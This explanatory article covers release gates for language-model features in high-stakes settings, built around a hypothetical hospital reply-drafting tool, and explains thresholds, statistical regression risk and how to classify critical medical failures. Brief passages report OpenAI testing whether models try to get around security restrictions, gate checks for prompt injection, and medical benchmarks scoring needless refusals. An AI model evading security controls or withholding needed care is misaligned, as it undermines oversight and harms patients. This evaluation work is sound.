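# Evaluation gates for releasing language model features in high-stakes settings

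## What a release gate is

A release gate is a rule, fixed before testing, that turns evaluation results into a decision to release, hold or block a new version of software. The rule has to come first because a team that has seen the scores can usually find a standard that the new version meets. Software teams have used such checkpoints for years. Gates for features built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are newer, and they matter most where an error can injure people or deprive them of money or rights. The candidate is the version a team proposes to release, and the baseline is the version now in use, which the team compares with the candidate.

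*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a working gate for a company's internal marketing assistant. To pass, a version had to succeed on at least 80% of test cases, keep track of the conversation in at least 90% of the multi-turn research tests, and handle at least 95% of the safety tests properly. It also had to cite a source in at least 80% of the answers that depended on looked-up information, and return 95% of its answers within 15 seconds. The gate ran 38 times over four weeks. Thirty-six runs passed and two failed, both because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one.

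A marketing assistant that loses its sources does limited harm. The stakes are higher for a hypothetical hospital whose patients write to their clinicians through an online portal. A language model drafts a reply to each message, and a clinician reads the draft, edits it and sends it. The hospital now has a candidate that runs on a newer model. It tests the candidate on 2,000 messages: 1,800 routine ones about things like appointments and forms, 120 about medication, and 80 in which the patient describes an emergency. All the numbers are made up.

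*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports on a reply-drafting feature that clinicians from 14 specialties at a large Dutch academic hospital could use for 16 weeks in 2024. One model classified each incoming message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model then drafted a reply using the message, a prompt (written instructions) specific to that category, and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as allergies and current medication. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots among them, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they sent.

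### Benchmarks, monitoring and safety cases

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and people often confuse it with a gate. Despite its name, *M-GATE* (2026) is a benchmark. It scores language models on grammar and translation, and no release depends on the outcome. Maiorano points out that the well-known benchmarks measure what a model can do in general, while a gate has to assess an application, meaning the model together with its prompts, data and safeguards. Even if the newer model led every medical benchmark, the invented hospital would still not know whether that model, under the hospital's own prompt, tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance.

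Monitoring takes place after release. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares it with testing before release in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Tests before release don't affect real users, and a team can repeat them after every change, but they create false confidence if the test cases don't resemble real use. Monitoring shows what users actually do and catches problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after those problems have reached someone. A draft that overlooks a heart attack harms no one in the hospital's test, but it could lead to a patient's death in live use.

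European law also separates testing before release from monitoring afterwards. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which is close to a legal description of a gate. The act requires the thresholds to suit the system's purpose but does not set them. *Article 72*, in the same text, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Neither duty applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Methods for monitoring are less settled than the law might suggest. The US standards agency NIST held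 three workshops on monitoring and heard repeated calls for guidance on how to do it (NIST, 2026).

OpenAI's September 2026 statement *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a safety case as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence, of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. The statement is about training new models, but the idea also fits a hospital feature. The hospital would have to explain why patients are safe overall. Its safety case would draw on the gate's results, but also on how carefully clinicians read the drafts, the portal's emergency instructions to patients, and how staff report mistakes, so it could be weak even if the candidate passed its gate.

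### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

In an ordinary software test, a programmer specifies an input and the output it should produce, and a computer checks that the program produces that output. For example, a function that converts pounds to kilograms must return the same number every time it is given the same weight. According to *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing software that contains language models, a single failure in a conventional regression test is enough to indicate that a change broke something.

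A language model can return different outputs for the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Setting it to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, removes most of the variation but not all. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because of how the servers grouped requests for processing, and the differences disappeared once the company used software whose results don't depend on the grouping.

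Whether variation between runs matters depends on what varies. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), one model wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the same program at temperature zero. They differed in variable names and comments, and all of them worked. A hospital can likewise accept "call an ambulance now" in one draft and "ring the emergency number immediately" in the next, but not a draft that omits the instruction. For this reason Anthropic recommends running each test case several times and treating success on it as a rate. A feature that handles a case correctly 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of doing so three times in a row.

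The second difficulty is that there is rarely one right answer to match against, which testers call the oracle problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same question can have many acceptable answers, and what is acceptable may depend on who is asking. A check has to let all the good replies through and still stop the bad ones. Comparing a reply's text with a reference answer cannot do that, because a dangerous reply may differ from a good one by a single "not".

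When engineers edit ordinary code, they can often trace which other parts depend on the edited part and test those. They can't trace the effects of a change to a language model in this way. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists paraphrase, formatting and minor changes of wording among the things that can shift a model's behaviour unexpectedly. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* tested one model on 80 fictional patient cases, using three prompts written as if for a patient, a general physician or an orthopaedic specialist. Two surgeons scored the 240 answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. The model did well on non-urgent cases with all three prompts, but its safety on urgent cases depended on the prompt. The patient version produced the highest rate of safety-critical errors,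 often because the model did not recognise the urgency. The study covered only one model and invented cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems, but it shows that changing a prompt can affect safety as well as tone.

Some changes come from outside the team. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that model providers update their models, sometimes without announcing a new version. Many features also look up documents or records before they answer. If the hospital replaces its medication leaflets, the drafts may change even though nobody has edited the software. The candidate is therefore the combination of model, prompt, settings and sources, and a change to any of them makes a new candidate that needs testing.

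Conventional software tests are still useful for the code around the model. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into an outer shell of conventional code, a middle layer that assembles the prompt, and the model at the core. Conventional tests work well on the shell but become less useful towards the core. Faults in the outer layers can also affect the inner ones, as when a formatting error in the shell garbles the prompt and leads to a bad answer. In the hospital, a conventional test can confirm that the system fetches the right patient's allergy list, but not that the draft took the allergy into account. Maiorano calculated that conventional tests alone would have let through both versions that the gate rejected. That comparison is somewhat circular, since the gate's own citation measure marked those versions as bad, but it shows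 that a feature can pass every conventional test and still leave out half its sources.

### The parts of a gate

A gate starts from test cases, which Anthropic defines as single tests with defined inputs and success criteria. It calls each attempt at a test case a trial. For the hospital, the input is a patient's message and the relevant part of the chart, and the criteria are what a draft must contain and what it must avoid. Anthropic advises keeping only cases on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

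A grader, which can be code, a person or another language model, then scores each output. Code is cheap and consistent, and could check whether a draft contains the emergency number. A nurse can judge whether the advice is sound, but is slower and more expensive. A language model grader, known as a judge, is far faster than the nurse, but how far to trust it is a separate question. Graders make mistakes, and in the scores these look the same as mistakes by the feature. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the grader had been marking "96.12" as wrong because it expected "96.124991…", and that some of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce. After the company fixed these faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

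The metric condenses the grades into a number, such as the share of drafts that are acceptable. The threshold is the value that number must reach, or stay below, for the gate to pass. There is no standard list of thresholds. *AgentDevel* (2026), a system that compares each candidate with the current version before promoting it, supplies the evidence but by design leaves the thresholds to its users. Maiorano based them on the assistant's usual performance. Its success rate was normally between about 92% and 95%, so a threshold of 80% left room for ordinary fluctuation. This method is sensible for detecting when something has broken, but poor for deciding how much harm patients should bear, because usual performance may not be good enough. For clinical use Maiorano suggests raising the safety threshold from 95% to at least 99%, a figure that the study did not test and that would still permit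 20 failures in the hospital's 2,000 messages.

A release gate compares metrics with thresholds to reach a decision, and its decision rule also has to cover missing results. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for features that answer from retrieved documents. In that gate, missing evidence can never produce a pass, and any result other than a pass goes to a human reviewer. Teams differ in how much they automate. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), one set of tests serves as the automatic gate, and two others produce reports for the people who make the release decision.

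A release gate needs a person who is accountable for the outcome and can defend the thresholds when someone eventually asks for an exception. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership approved or rejected the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions. The invented hospital could rely on one named person, perhaps its medical director, to approve the thresholds before the test and sign the decision after it.

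### How much a measured rate can tell

Nearly every metric in a gate is a sample proportion, which is the number of cases with some property divided by the number of cases tested. If graders accept 90 drafts out of 100, the sample proportion is 90%. The team wants to know the rate over all the messages that patients might send, but a different 100 messages might have given 86% or 93%.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the measured value. The name describes the method. If the team drew a fresh sample many times and calculated an interval from each, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the simplest version is

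p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 90 acceptable drafts out of 100, this gives 90% plus or minus 5.9 percentage points, or roughly 84% to 96%. With 360 out of 400, the proportion is the same, but the interval shrinks to about 87% to 93%. Halving the width takes four times as many cases. If the threshold is 85%, both samples score above it, but only the larger one is good evidence that the true rate is above it too. The simple formula also fails when errors are very rare. If a sample contains no failures, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the feature never fails.

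Intervals matter just as much when a team compares two versions. *M-GATE* reports each model's grammar score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.04 either way, and advises readers not to rank models whose scores differ by less than 0.05. If a hospital promotes a candidate model because it scored slightly higher than the baseline, the difference may be due to chance.

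The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were drawn. It is valid only if the cases are independent, the cases resemble real use, and the grader is right. Maiorano gives the assistant's average safety score as 97.1%, with an interval from 96.8% to 97.4%. The interval is narrow largely because successive runs returned the same score, 97% in most of the first 20. It describes the average over those 38 runs, and is weak evidence of how often the assistant would fail with new users. Similarly, running one emergency message ten times shows how steadily the feature handles that message, but the hospital has still tested only one emergency.

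## How test results become a decision to release, hold or block

A gate usually relies on several measurements, and they rarely all support the same decision. The hospital's candidate might write clearer replies than the baseline and save clinicians editing time, yet miss two more emergencies. The team has to decide before the test how to combine results like these.

### Adding scores up or requiring every condition

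A weighted total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by a weight for its importance. The candidate passes if the total meets a single threshold, so strong results can offset weak ones. A conjunctive rule sets a separate threshold for each measurement, and the candidate passes only if it meets all of them.

Maiorano's gate rejected two versions that a gate requiring an average score of 80% would have released. Both scored 100% for task success, 100% for keeping track of the conversation and 97% for safety, but only 50% for citations, for a plain average of 86.75%. The first three scores average 99%, so if citations carry a weight w and the other measures share the rest equally, the total is 99 − 49w, which falls below 80 only when w is more than about 0.39. To set a weight that protected citations, the team would have had to guess beforehand how well the versions would score on everything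 else.

Weighted totals suit qualities that people would willingly trade against each other. If the candidate's drafts are slightly less warm but take half as long to correct, the hospital may well prefer them, yet a strict threshold for warmth could block the release. Totals are also less sensitive to a chance failure on a single test. Each condition added to a conjunctive gate may stop a bad version, but it also makes a good one more likely to be rejected by chance. If a good candidate has a 95% chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, it will pass a gate with five conditions 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and one with twenty only 36% of the time.

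In high-stakes settings, the argument for a conjunctive rule is that some failures shouldn't be offset by good results elsewhere. No number of well-written replies about appointments makes up for failing to send a patient with chest pain to hospital. Rejections are also easy to explain, because the team can point to the condition that failed. The hospital could use both rules, with separate thresholds for emergencies and medication, and a weighted total for tone, clarity and editing time.

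### Five thresholds and three outcomes

Under Maiorano's rule, a version goes forward only if it meets all five thresholds. The gate rejects a version if any score falls below 70% of its threshold, and holds anything in between for engineers to examine by hand. For citations, the rejection line was 56%, and both bad versions scored below it. None of the 38 runs ended in a hold, so the study doesn't show how well people decide borderline cases.

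Such a rule must be written carefully. Maiorano's published pseudocode treats higher values as better for every measurement, so if followed literally, it would reject a version for answering in under 10.5 seconds. The gate that actually ran did not do this, since it released versions that answered within about 8 seconds.

Maiorano also recalculated the 38 decisions with parts of the gate removed. Without the citation condition, the gate would have released both bad versions. Removing the safety condition changed no decisions, but this is weak evidence against having one, because the safety score never fell below 96% and there were no safety failures for it to catch. The study had only two failures, both of the same kind, so it shows only which condition mattered for those two.

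A gate can also miss faults that its measurements ought to cover. Maiorano had two people and a language model grade 60 individual answers, 40 that the automatic checks had passed and 20 that they had failed, without seeing the verdicts. The grading model rejected 9 of the 40 passed answers for faults such as truncated text or invented product features. It accepted 13 of the 20 failed answers, 9 of which had failed only because they were slow, which graders could not tell from the text. The graders were also imperfect, since the two people agreed on 83% of the answers.

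Maiorano describes the 95% safety threshold as near-zero tolerance, with the other 5% left for borderline cases. Safety tests for a marketing assistant mostly check whether it resists manipulation and refuses harmful requests, but a safety failure in the hospital could be a missed heart attack. A 95% threshold would let 4 of the 80 emergency drafts omit the advice to call an ambulance. If the hospital pooled its 120 medication messages with the 80 emergencies, the same threshold would allow ten failures, and all ten could be emergencies. If 20 patients a week write in with an emergency, a 5% failure rate means one bad draft a week on average, and the 99% threshold that Maiorano suggests for healthcare would allow one every five weeks. Clinicians may catch some of these, but the hospital would still have to justify relying on them.

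### Critical checks and missing evidence

*AGO AI Quality Gate* describes AGO, a gate in use at an Italian consulting firm whose consultants have to defend the decisions they sign. AGO runs each check in one of three modes. A failure in observe mode appears in the report but doesn't affect the decision, a failure in review mode sends the case to a person, and a failure in block mode blocks the release.

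Some checks block the release whenever they fail, even if a team has set them to observe by mistake or tried to switch them off in its settings under deadline pressure. The fixed list of these checks covers personal data or passwords in an answer, forbidden phrases, missing or wrong source documents, signs of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack the model) and output in the wrong format. The hospital could add drafts that reveal another patient's records to such a list.

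AGO then combines the verdicts on single cases under a strict rule. One blocked case blocks the whole version, one case that needs review sends it to review, and only a version that passes every case can go forward automatically. This is workable for the firm, whose test sets have between tens and a few hundred cases, but the hospital has 2,000. Even if each draft had a 99.9% chance of passing, all 2,000 would pass only about 14% of the time, and most candidates would go to a human reviewer. AGO's designers accept that people will make most of the difficult decisions, but a hospital that copied the rule would need enough staff to do the reviewing.

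The same strictness applies to missing results. Suppose the hospital's grading software crashes on 10 of the 80 emergency drafts and the other 70 are all acceptable. AGO would mark the 10 cases as "not evaluable" and send the candidate to review, whereas a script that ignored them would report a pass rate of 100%. AGO also does not correct invalid output from a judge. If the judge returns text instead of a number, or a score well outside the range from 0 to 1, AGO records an error and flags it for a person to check. Replacing the invalid score with zero would wrongly count the draft as very poor, and lowering a score of 7 to 1 would wrongly give it a perfect mark.

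### The probability that the candidate is worse

AGO also compares the candidate with the baseline statistically. It starts with each slice separately. Suppose the hospital tests n drafts in a slice and k of them pass. Nobody knows the true pass rate p, and AGO begins by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the true rate were p, the probability of getting those particular passes and failures would be

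pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each value of p by this expression. The starting probabilities are all equal, so the expression alone determines the shape of the resulting curve, which shows how plausible each pass rate is after the test. The curve is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and its mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The method is called beta-binomial because it pairs this distribution with a binomial count of passes.

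If 76 of the 80 emergency drafts pass, the curve's mean is 77/82, or 93.9%, and 95% of its area lies between about 88% and 98%. Unlike the simple confidence interval, this range doesn't shrink to zero width when every draft passes.

AGO next combines the slices into one overall rate R for each version, by default weighting each slice by its share of the test cases. For the hospital that would be 90% for routine messages, 6% for medication and 4% for emergencies. A computer draws random pass rates from the curves, works out R for both versions, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which the candidate is worse by more than the margin, written δ, is the regression risk:

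ρ = P(R for the candidate < R for the baseline − δ)

The default margin is 0.03, or three percentage points. AGO blocks the candidate if ρ is at least 0.8, sends it to review if ρ is at least 0.5, and otherwise lets it pass this comparison. For example, suppose both versions are tested on 200 cases in a single slice, and the baseline passes 174 while the candidate passes 166. The observed drop is four points, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 3.6 points. That makes ρ roughly 0.61, so the candidate goes to review.

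This comparison could hide a serious decline in how the feature handles the hospital's emergencies. If the pass rate on emergencies fell from 95% to 70%, the overall rate would fall by one point, well inside the margin. *AGO AI Quality Gate* reports an interval for each slice, allows other weights, and suggests separate margins for slices as an extension. The hospital would need that extension or a separate threshold for emergencies.

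AGO also treats the two sets of results as unrelated, even when both versions answered the same messages. This overstates the uncertainty, and comparing the versions case by case would reduce it. The extra uncertainty turns some releases into reviews, which is cautious, but it can also turn a block into a review.

### Unsafe promotion and false alarms

A gate can make two kinds of mistake. It can release a candidate that is actually worse than the gate allows (an unsafe promotion), or it can hold or block a candidate that is no worse than the baseline (a false alarm). In real projects nobody knows for certain which candidates are worse, so *AGO AI Quality Gate* measured both mistakes on simulated test results.

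The simulated baseline passed 90% of general cases, 85% of specialist cases and 80% of critical cases. The simulation covered three situations, in which the candidate was five points worse than the baseline in every slice, equal to it, or five points better. It ran each situation 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, from 20 to 200 cases. For comparison, a naive gate released the candidate whenever its observed pass rate was no more than three points below the baseline's. The table gives percentages for four of the sample sizes under AGO's stricter setting, which sends a candidate to review when ρ reaches 0.40.

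| Test cases | Worse candidates released, naive | Worse candidates released, AGO | Unchanged candidates stopped, naive | Unchanged candidates stopped, AGO | Better candidates released, AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 33.0 | 40.3 | 48.6 | 71.5 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 39.3 | 85.1 |
| 100 | 38.4 | 29.9 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 95.9 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 22.2 | 17.9 | 23.8 | 99.4 |

Across all five test-set sizes, the naive gate released between 29.3% and 41.8% of the worse candidates, and AGO released between 22.2% and 35.1%. AGO did better at every size, but both rates would concern a hospital. With 200 cases, AGO still released more than one in five of the worse candidates without any human review.

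The naive gate's failures are mostly due to chance. With 200 cases per version, the observed difference typically differs from the true one by about 3.6 points. A candidate that is really five points worse falls within the margin if the test understates the gap by at least two points, which happens about 29% of the time.

AGO's advantage comes mainly from being stricter. When the observed drop is exactly three points, the true drop is about equally likely to be larger or smaller, so ρ is close to 0.5. A gate that triggers review at 0.5 therefore behaves almost the same as the naive gate. At that default, AGO released between 29.8% and 43.9% of the worse candidates, which is no improvement. With a threshold of 0.40 and 200 cases, the observed drop has to stay below roughly two points to avoid review. A naive gate with a two-point margin would give similar results at that sample size, with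 a similar rise in false alarms.

The outcome also depends on the reviewers. With 200 cases, AGO sent 41.6% of the worse candidates to review and blocked 36.2%. If the reviewers approved half of those they saw, about 43% of the worse candidates would be released in total, more than the naive gate released. The simulation did not include reviewers, and it tested the statistical comparison without AGO's other checks, so it doesn't give the error rate of the complete gate.

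Where to put the review line depends on what each mistake costs. Call the cost of an unsafe promotion B and the cost of a false alarm F. Releasing a candidate then costs ρ × B on average, and stopping it costs (1 − ρ) × F. Releasing is the cheaper choice only when

ρ < F/(F + B)

A review threshold of ρ = 0.40 suits a team that considers an unsafe promotion 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems far too low for patient messages. If the hospital considers an unsafe promotion 20 times as bad, it should ask for review once ρ reaches about 0.05. In the simulated setting with 200 cases, this threshold would cut unsafe promotions to around 2%, by a rough calculation, but it would also hold nearly four in five unchanged candidates for review. Few new versions would then be released without review, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start approving everything.

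More test cases make both mistakes less likely. The naive gate would need about 1,800 cases for each version to release only 5% of candidates that are five points worse. The hospital has 2,000 cases, but only 80 are emergencies. If it ran the same comparison on the emergencies alone, with pass rates like those in the simulation, it would release more than a third of the candidates that had become five points worse at handling them. Collecting several hundred more emergency messages would probably improve safety more than any refinement of the formula.

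### Choosing the margin

The margin is the smallest drop in performance that the gate counts as important. If it is set to zero, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline will score lower about half the time and raise a false alarm. A wide margin avoids these false alarms but allows some real harm. On the hospital's 2,000 messages, a drop of three points, AGO's default margin, would mean 60 more bad drafts. That may be acceptable if the drafts are clumsy replies about car parking, but it clearly isn't if they concern drug doses.

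Small losses can also add up. If each candidate is two points worse than the version before it, each one stays within a three-point margin, but after five releases the feature is ten points worse than when it started. A fixed threshold limits the total loss because it doesn't move with the baseline.

A fixed threshold can allow a large drop in performance. Maiorano set the success threshold so far below the assistant's usual performance that a new version could have lost twelve points and still passed. A comparison with the previous version would probably have caught that drop. The hospital needs both a threshold for the lowest performance it will accept and a limit on how far performance may fall in a single release.

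### Gates in stages

Some companies spread the decision over several gates, and passing each one lets a model reach more people or systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the handling of its most advanced models into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

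OpenAI uses different evidence at each stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and watching what it does, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's source code, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it acts. Public release requires further safety tests, including tests by outside organisations for the most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also reviews the warnings that its monitoring raised during internal use as evidence for the public release decision.

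The hospital could do something similar by trying the candidate on test messages, then with a few clinicians, and finally in every department. If three gates each released 22% of bad candidates and their errors were unrelated, together they would release about 1% of them. In practice the errors are often related. For example, all three gates may miss the same fault if nobody has thought to test messages that parents write for their children.

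Company reviews also leave more to judgement than Maiorano's thresholds do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would not deploy a model whose capabilities reached the High level until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the next level, Critical, the same condition also applied during development. The framework fixed the capability levels that triggered this requirement, but leadership still had to decide what counted as sufficient. In September 2026 OpenAI argued for an even earlier gate, which would require structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could continue.

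Anthropic held models back at three points in 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. It also quotes chief executive Dario Amodei on two separate holds. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs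 that detect harmful requests, were not good enough. It had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing.

These holds resemble the middle outcome in Maiorano's gate, but the condition for ending them is less exact. In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei names what has to improve but gives no figure that would end the pause, and he says the six-week delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A company that defines success this loosely can be stricter than any threshold it might have written down, or it can persuade itself to release when a competitor gets ahead. The competitive pressure is considerable. Lotz reports that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The hospital is not in such a race, but its staff may be just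 as impatient for a better version, and a written condition for ending a hold would make it harder for them to approve one without proper scrutiny.

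## Which failures count as critical

A separate threshold for critical failures is only useful if graders can recognise those failures in the drafts. For each error, the hospital needs to ask how bad the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely someone is to catch the error first. Asking only whether an error could harm the patient is too broad to help much, since even a misspelt clinic name could send someone to the wrong building.

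The hospital could call an error critical if it could kill a patient or cause lasting harm, unless there is good evidence that someone would nearly always catch it in time. Anyone who wants to leave a dangerous error off the list has to supply that evidence. For example, a draft that tells a patient with stroke symptoms to wait for a phone call may cause harm that later treatment can't reverse, whereas a patient given the wrong date for a blood test can rebook.

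This definition ignores how often a failure occurs. A tenfold overdose is critical even if it appears in only one draft out of 50,000, while a spelling mistake in a third of all drafts is not. The hospital accounts for frequency when it compares the measured error rate with the threshold. If it also treated rare failures as less critical, it would count rarity twice, and the gate would no longer cover the rarest disasters.

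The same mistake can be trivial in one setting and critical in another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) sorts the errors of software that reads invoices and bank statements into five classes. A wrong date might be class C2 if people only use it to search for the document, but C4 if it determines a filing deadline. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

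| Class | What the error affects | Possible hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Appearance only | Uneven spacing |
| C1 | A minor descriptive detail | Wrong name for a waiting area |
| C2 | Day-to-day operations | Wrong appointment time |
| C3 | Significant money, or someone's identity | Reply addressed to the wrong patient |
| C4 | Safety, compliance or a legal duty | No advice to call an ambulance |

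### Omissions and wrong advice

An error of commission is giving harmful advice, and an error of omission is failing to give advice the patient needed. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures both. Its benchmark has 100 cases, adapted from doctors' written requests for specialist advice, and 1,000 variants with details changed. For these cases, the researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, 7 and 3 mild harm, and 4 to 6 no clear harm.

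Researchers tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. A doctor who followed the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any system's advice.

These figures do not measure how often real patients are harmed. The grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the task. Most of the cases were also puzzling rather than urgent. Even so, a gate that checks only for dangerous statements would probably miss most of the severe errors. To catch omissions, the hospital has to list what each reply must contain before it sees any drafts.

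The hospital shouldn't copy the benchmark's rule for severe errors, though. Wu and colleagues count an error as severe only if all three physicians rate it so, and otherwise move it down a level. That is sensible for a study meant to avoid exaggerating harm, but in a release gate one dissenting clinician could stop a missed heart attack from counting as critical. The benchmark's overall score has a similar problem, because it weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24, so 25 mild errors count for more than one severe one. Wu and colleagues chose weights that kept the ranking of models stable, rather than measuring how much worse a severe error is.

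Counting harmful answers separately can show differences between models that an average score does not show. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, checks each answer for unsafe advice and unsafe omissions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average score (67.1% and 66.8%), but 27.0% of Sonnet's answers failed at least one of these checks, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. In *NPCBench* (2026), which covers a cancer of the upper throat, the model with the best average still made a major error in 14.6% of its answers.

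### Late answers, refusals and long conversations

Correct advice can come too late to help. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 invented clinical scenarios and counted the tokens (words or parts of words) before the first concrete instruction. In 98 of the 3,600 responses, the model never gave a usable instruction. GPT-5.2 gave 86 of those responses, apparently because it returned 86 empty replies, 85 of them after reaching its output length limit.

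Counting tokens measures only part of the delay. The hospital could treat an emergency draft as a critical failure if the advice to call an ambulance doesn't appear in the first two sentences. But even a perfect draft won't help the patient if the clinician doesn't open it until the next morning. The hospital has to measure that wait separately, because no change to the model will shorten it.

Whether a needless refusal is critical depends on how it affects the patient. A draft that declines to say where the car park is only annoys them. Gringras scores omissions from 0 to 4. A score of 3 means the reply sends people to help they have already said they can't get, and 4 means it doesn't engage with their problem at all.

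Whether a failure is critical can be difficult to judge. In one scenario, a patient who takes a high dose of the sedative alprazolam has ten days of pills left and a six-week wait for a psychiatrist. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a schedule for cutting down. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to give one in all five graded replies, though it gave one every time when the question came from a psychiatrist. But each reply to the patient warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. According to the benchmark's reference answer, ten days is also too short to come off the drug safely. For the hospital, a draft like this would be critical if it left out the warning or gave the patient no realistic way to get more medication, but not just because it declined to write a schedule.

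Harm can also build up over several messages. A patient might report indigestion on Monday, an aching arm on Tuesday and sweating on Wednesday, and get three replies that each seem reasonable. To catch this, the hospital has to grade the whole exchange and decide at which message a competent clinician would have acted. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) grades communication quality by the pattern across the conversation instead of by single replies. It also tells the grader to give 4 out of 5 to a conversation that is too short to assess. In a release gate, that would turn missing evidence into a good mark, so the hospital should record such a case as not evaluated.

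### Errors that a clinician would notice

Some errors can be classified as less serious because a clinician reads every draft and would normally notice them. For example, a clinician will probably spot a reply that begins with another patient's name, and software can check for it as well. Omissions are harder to notice, because an incomplete answer can look exactly like a complete one.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. The plans scored better with help from GPT-5.4, but still lower than those of many AI systems working alone, and the physicians often left out the model's good recommendations. The physicians and the model each included appropriate actions that the other had missed. Clinicians can therefore repair some omissions, but the hospital can't assume they will repair nearly all of them.

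Lonkar proposes measuring human review by sorting its results into four groups: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes something that was right, or passes an unclear case to someone else. The hospital could plant known errors in practice drafts and count how many the clinicians correct. If they correct 90% of drafts that miss an emergency, and the feature produces one such draft a week, one would still reach a patient about every ten weeks. Review makes these errors less likely to reach patients, but those that do are no less dangerous, so the error should stay on the critical list.

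### HealthBench and the worst of several answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is one of the best-known medical benchmarks for language models. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote more than 48,000 criteria for grading the replies, each worth a positive or negative number of points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by all the positive points available.

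The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, illustrates the scoring with a patient who is nervous about starting insulin. A reply can earn 5 points for explaining why the patient needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing a fear of needles and 4 for recommending a doctor's advice on the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information. A reply that meets all four criteria but also invents clinical information scores 14 out of 22, or 64%. One that leaves out only the safety monitoring scores 68%, and the hospital cannot tell from either score whether a critical failure occurred.

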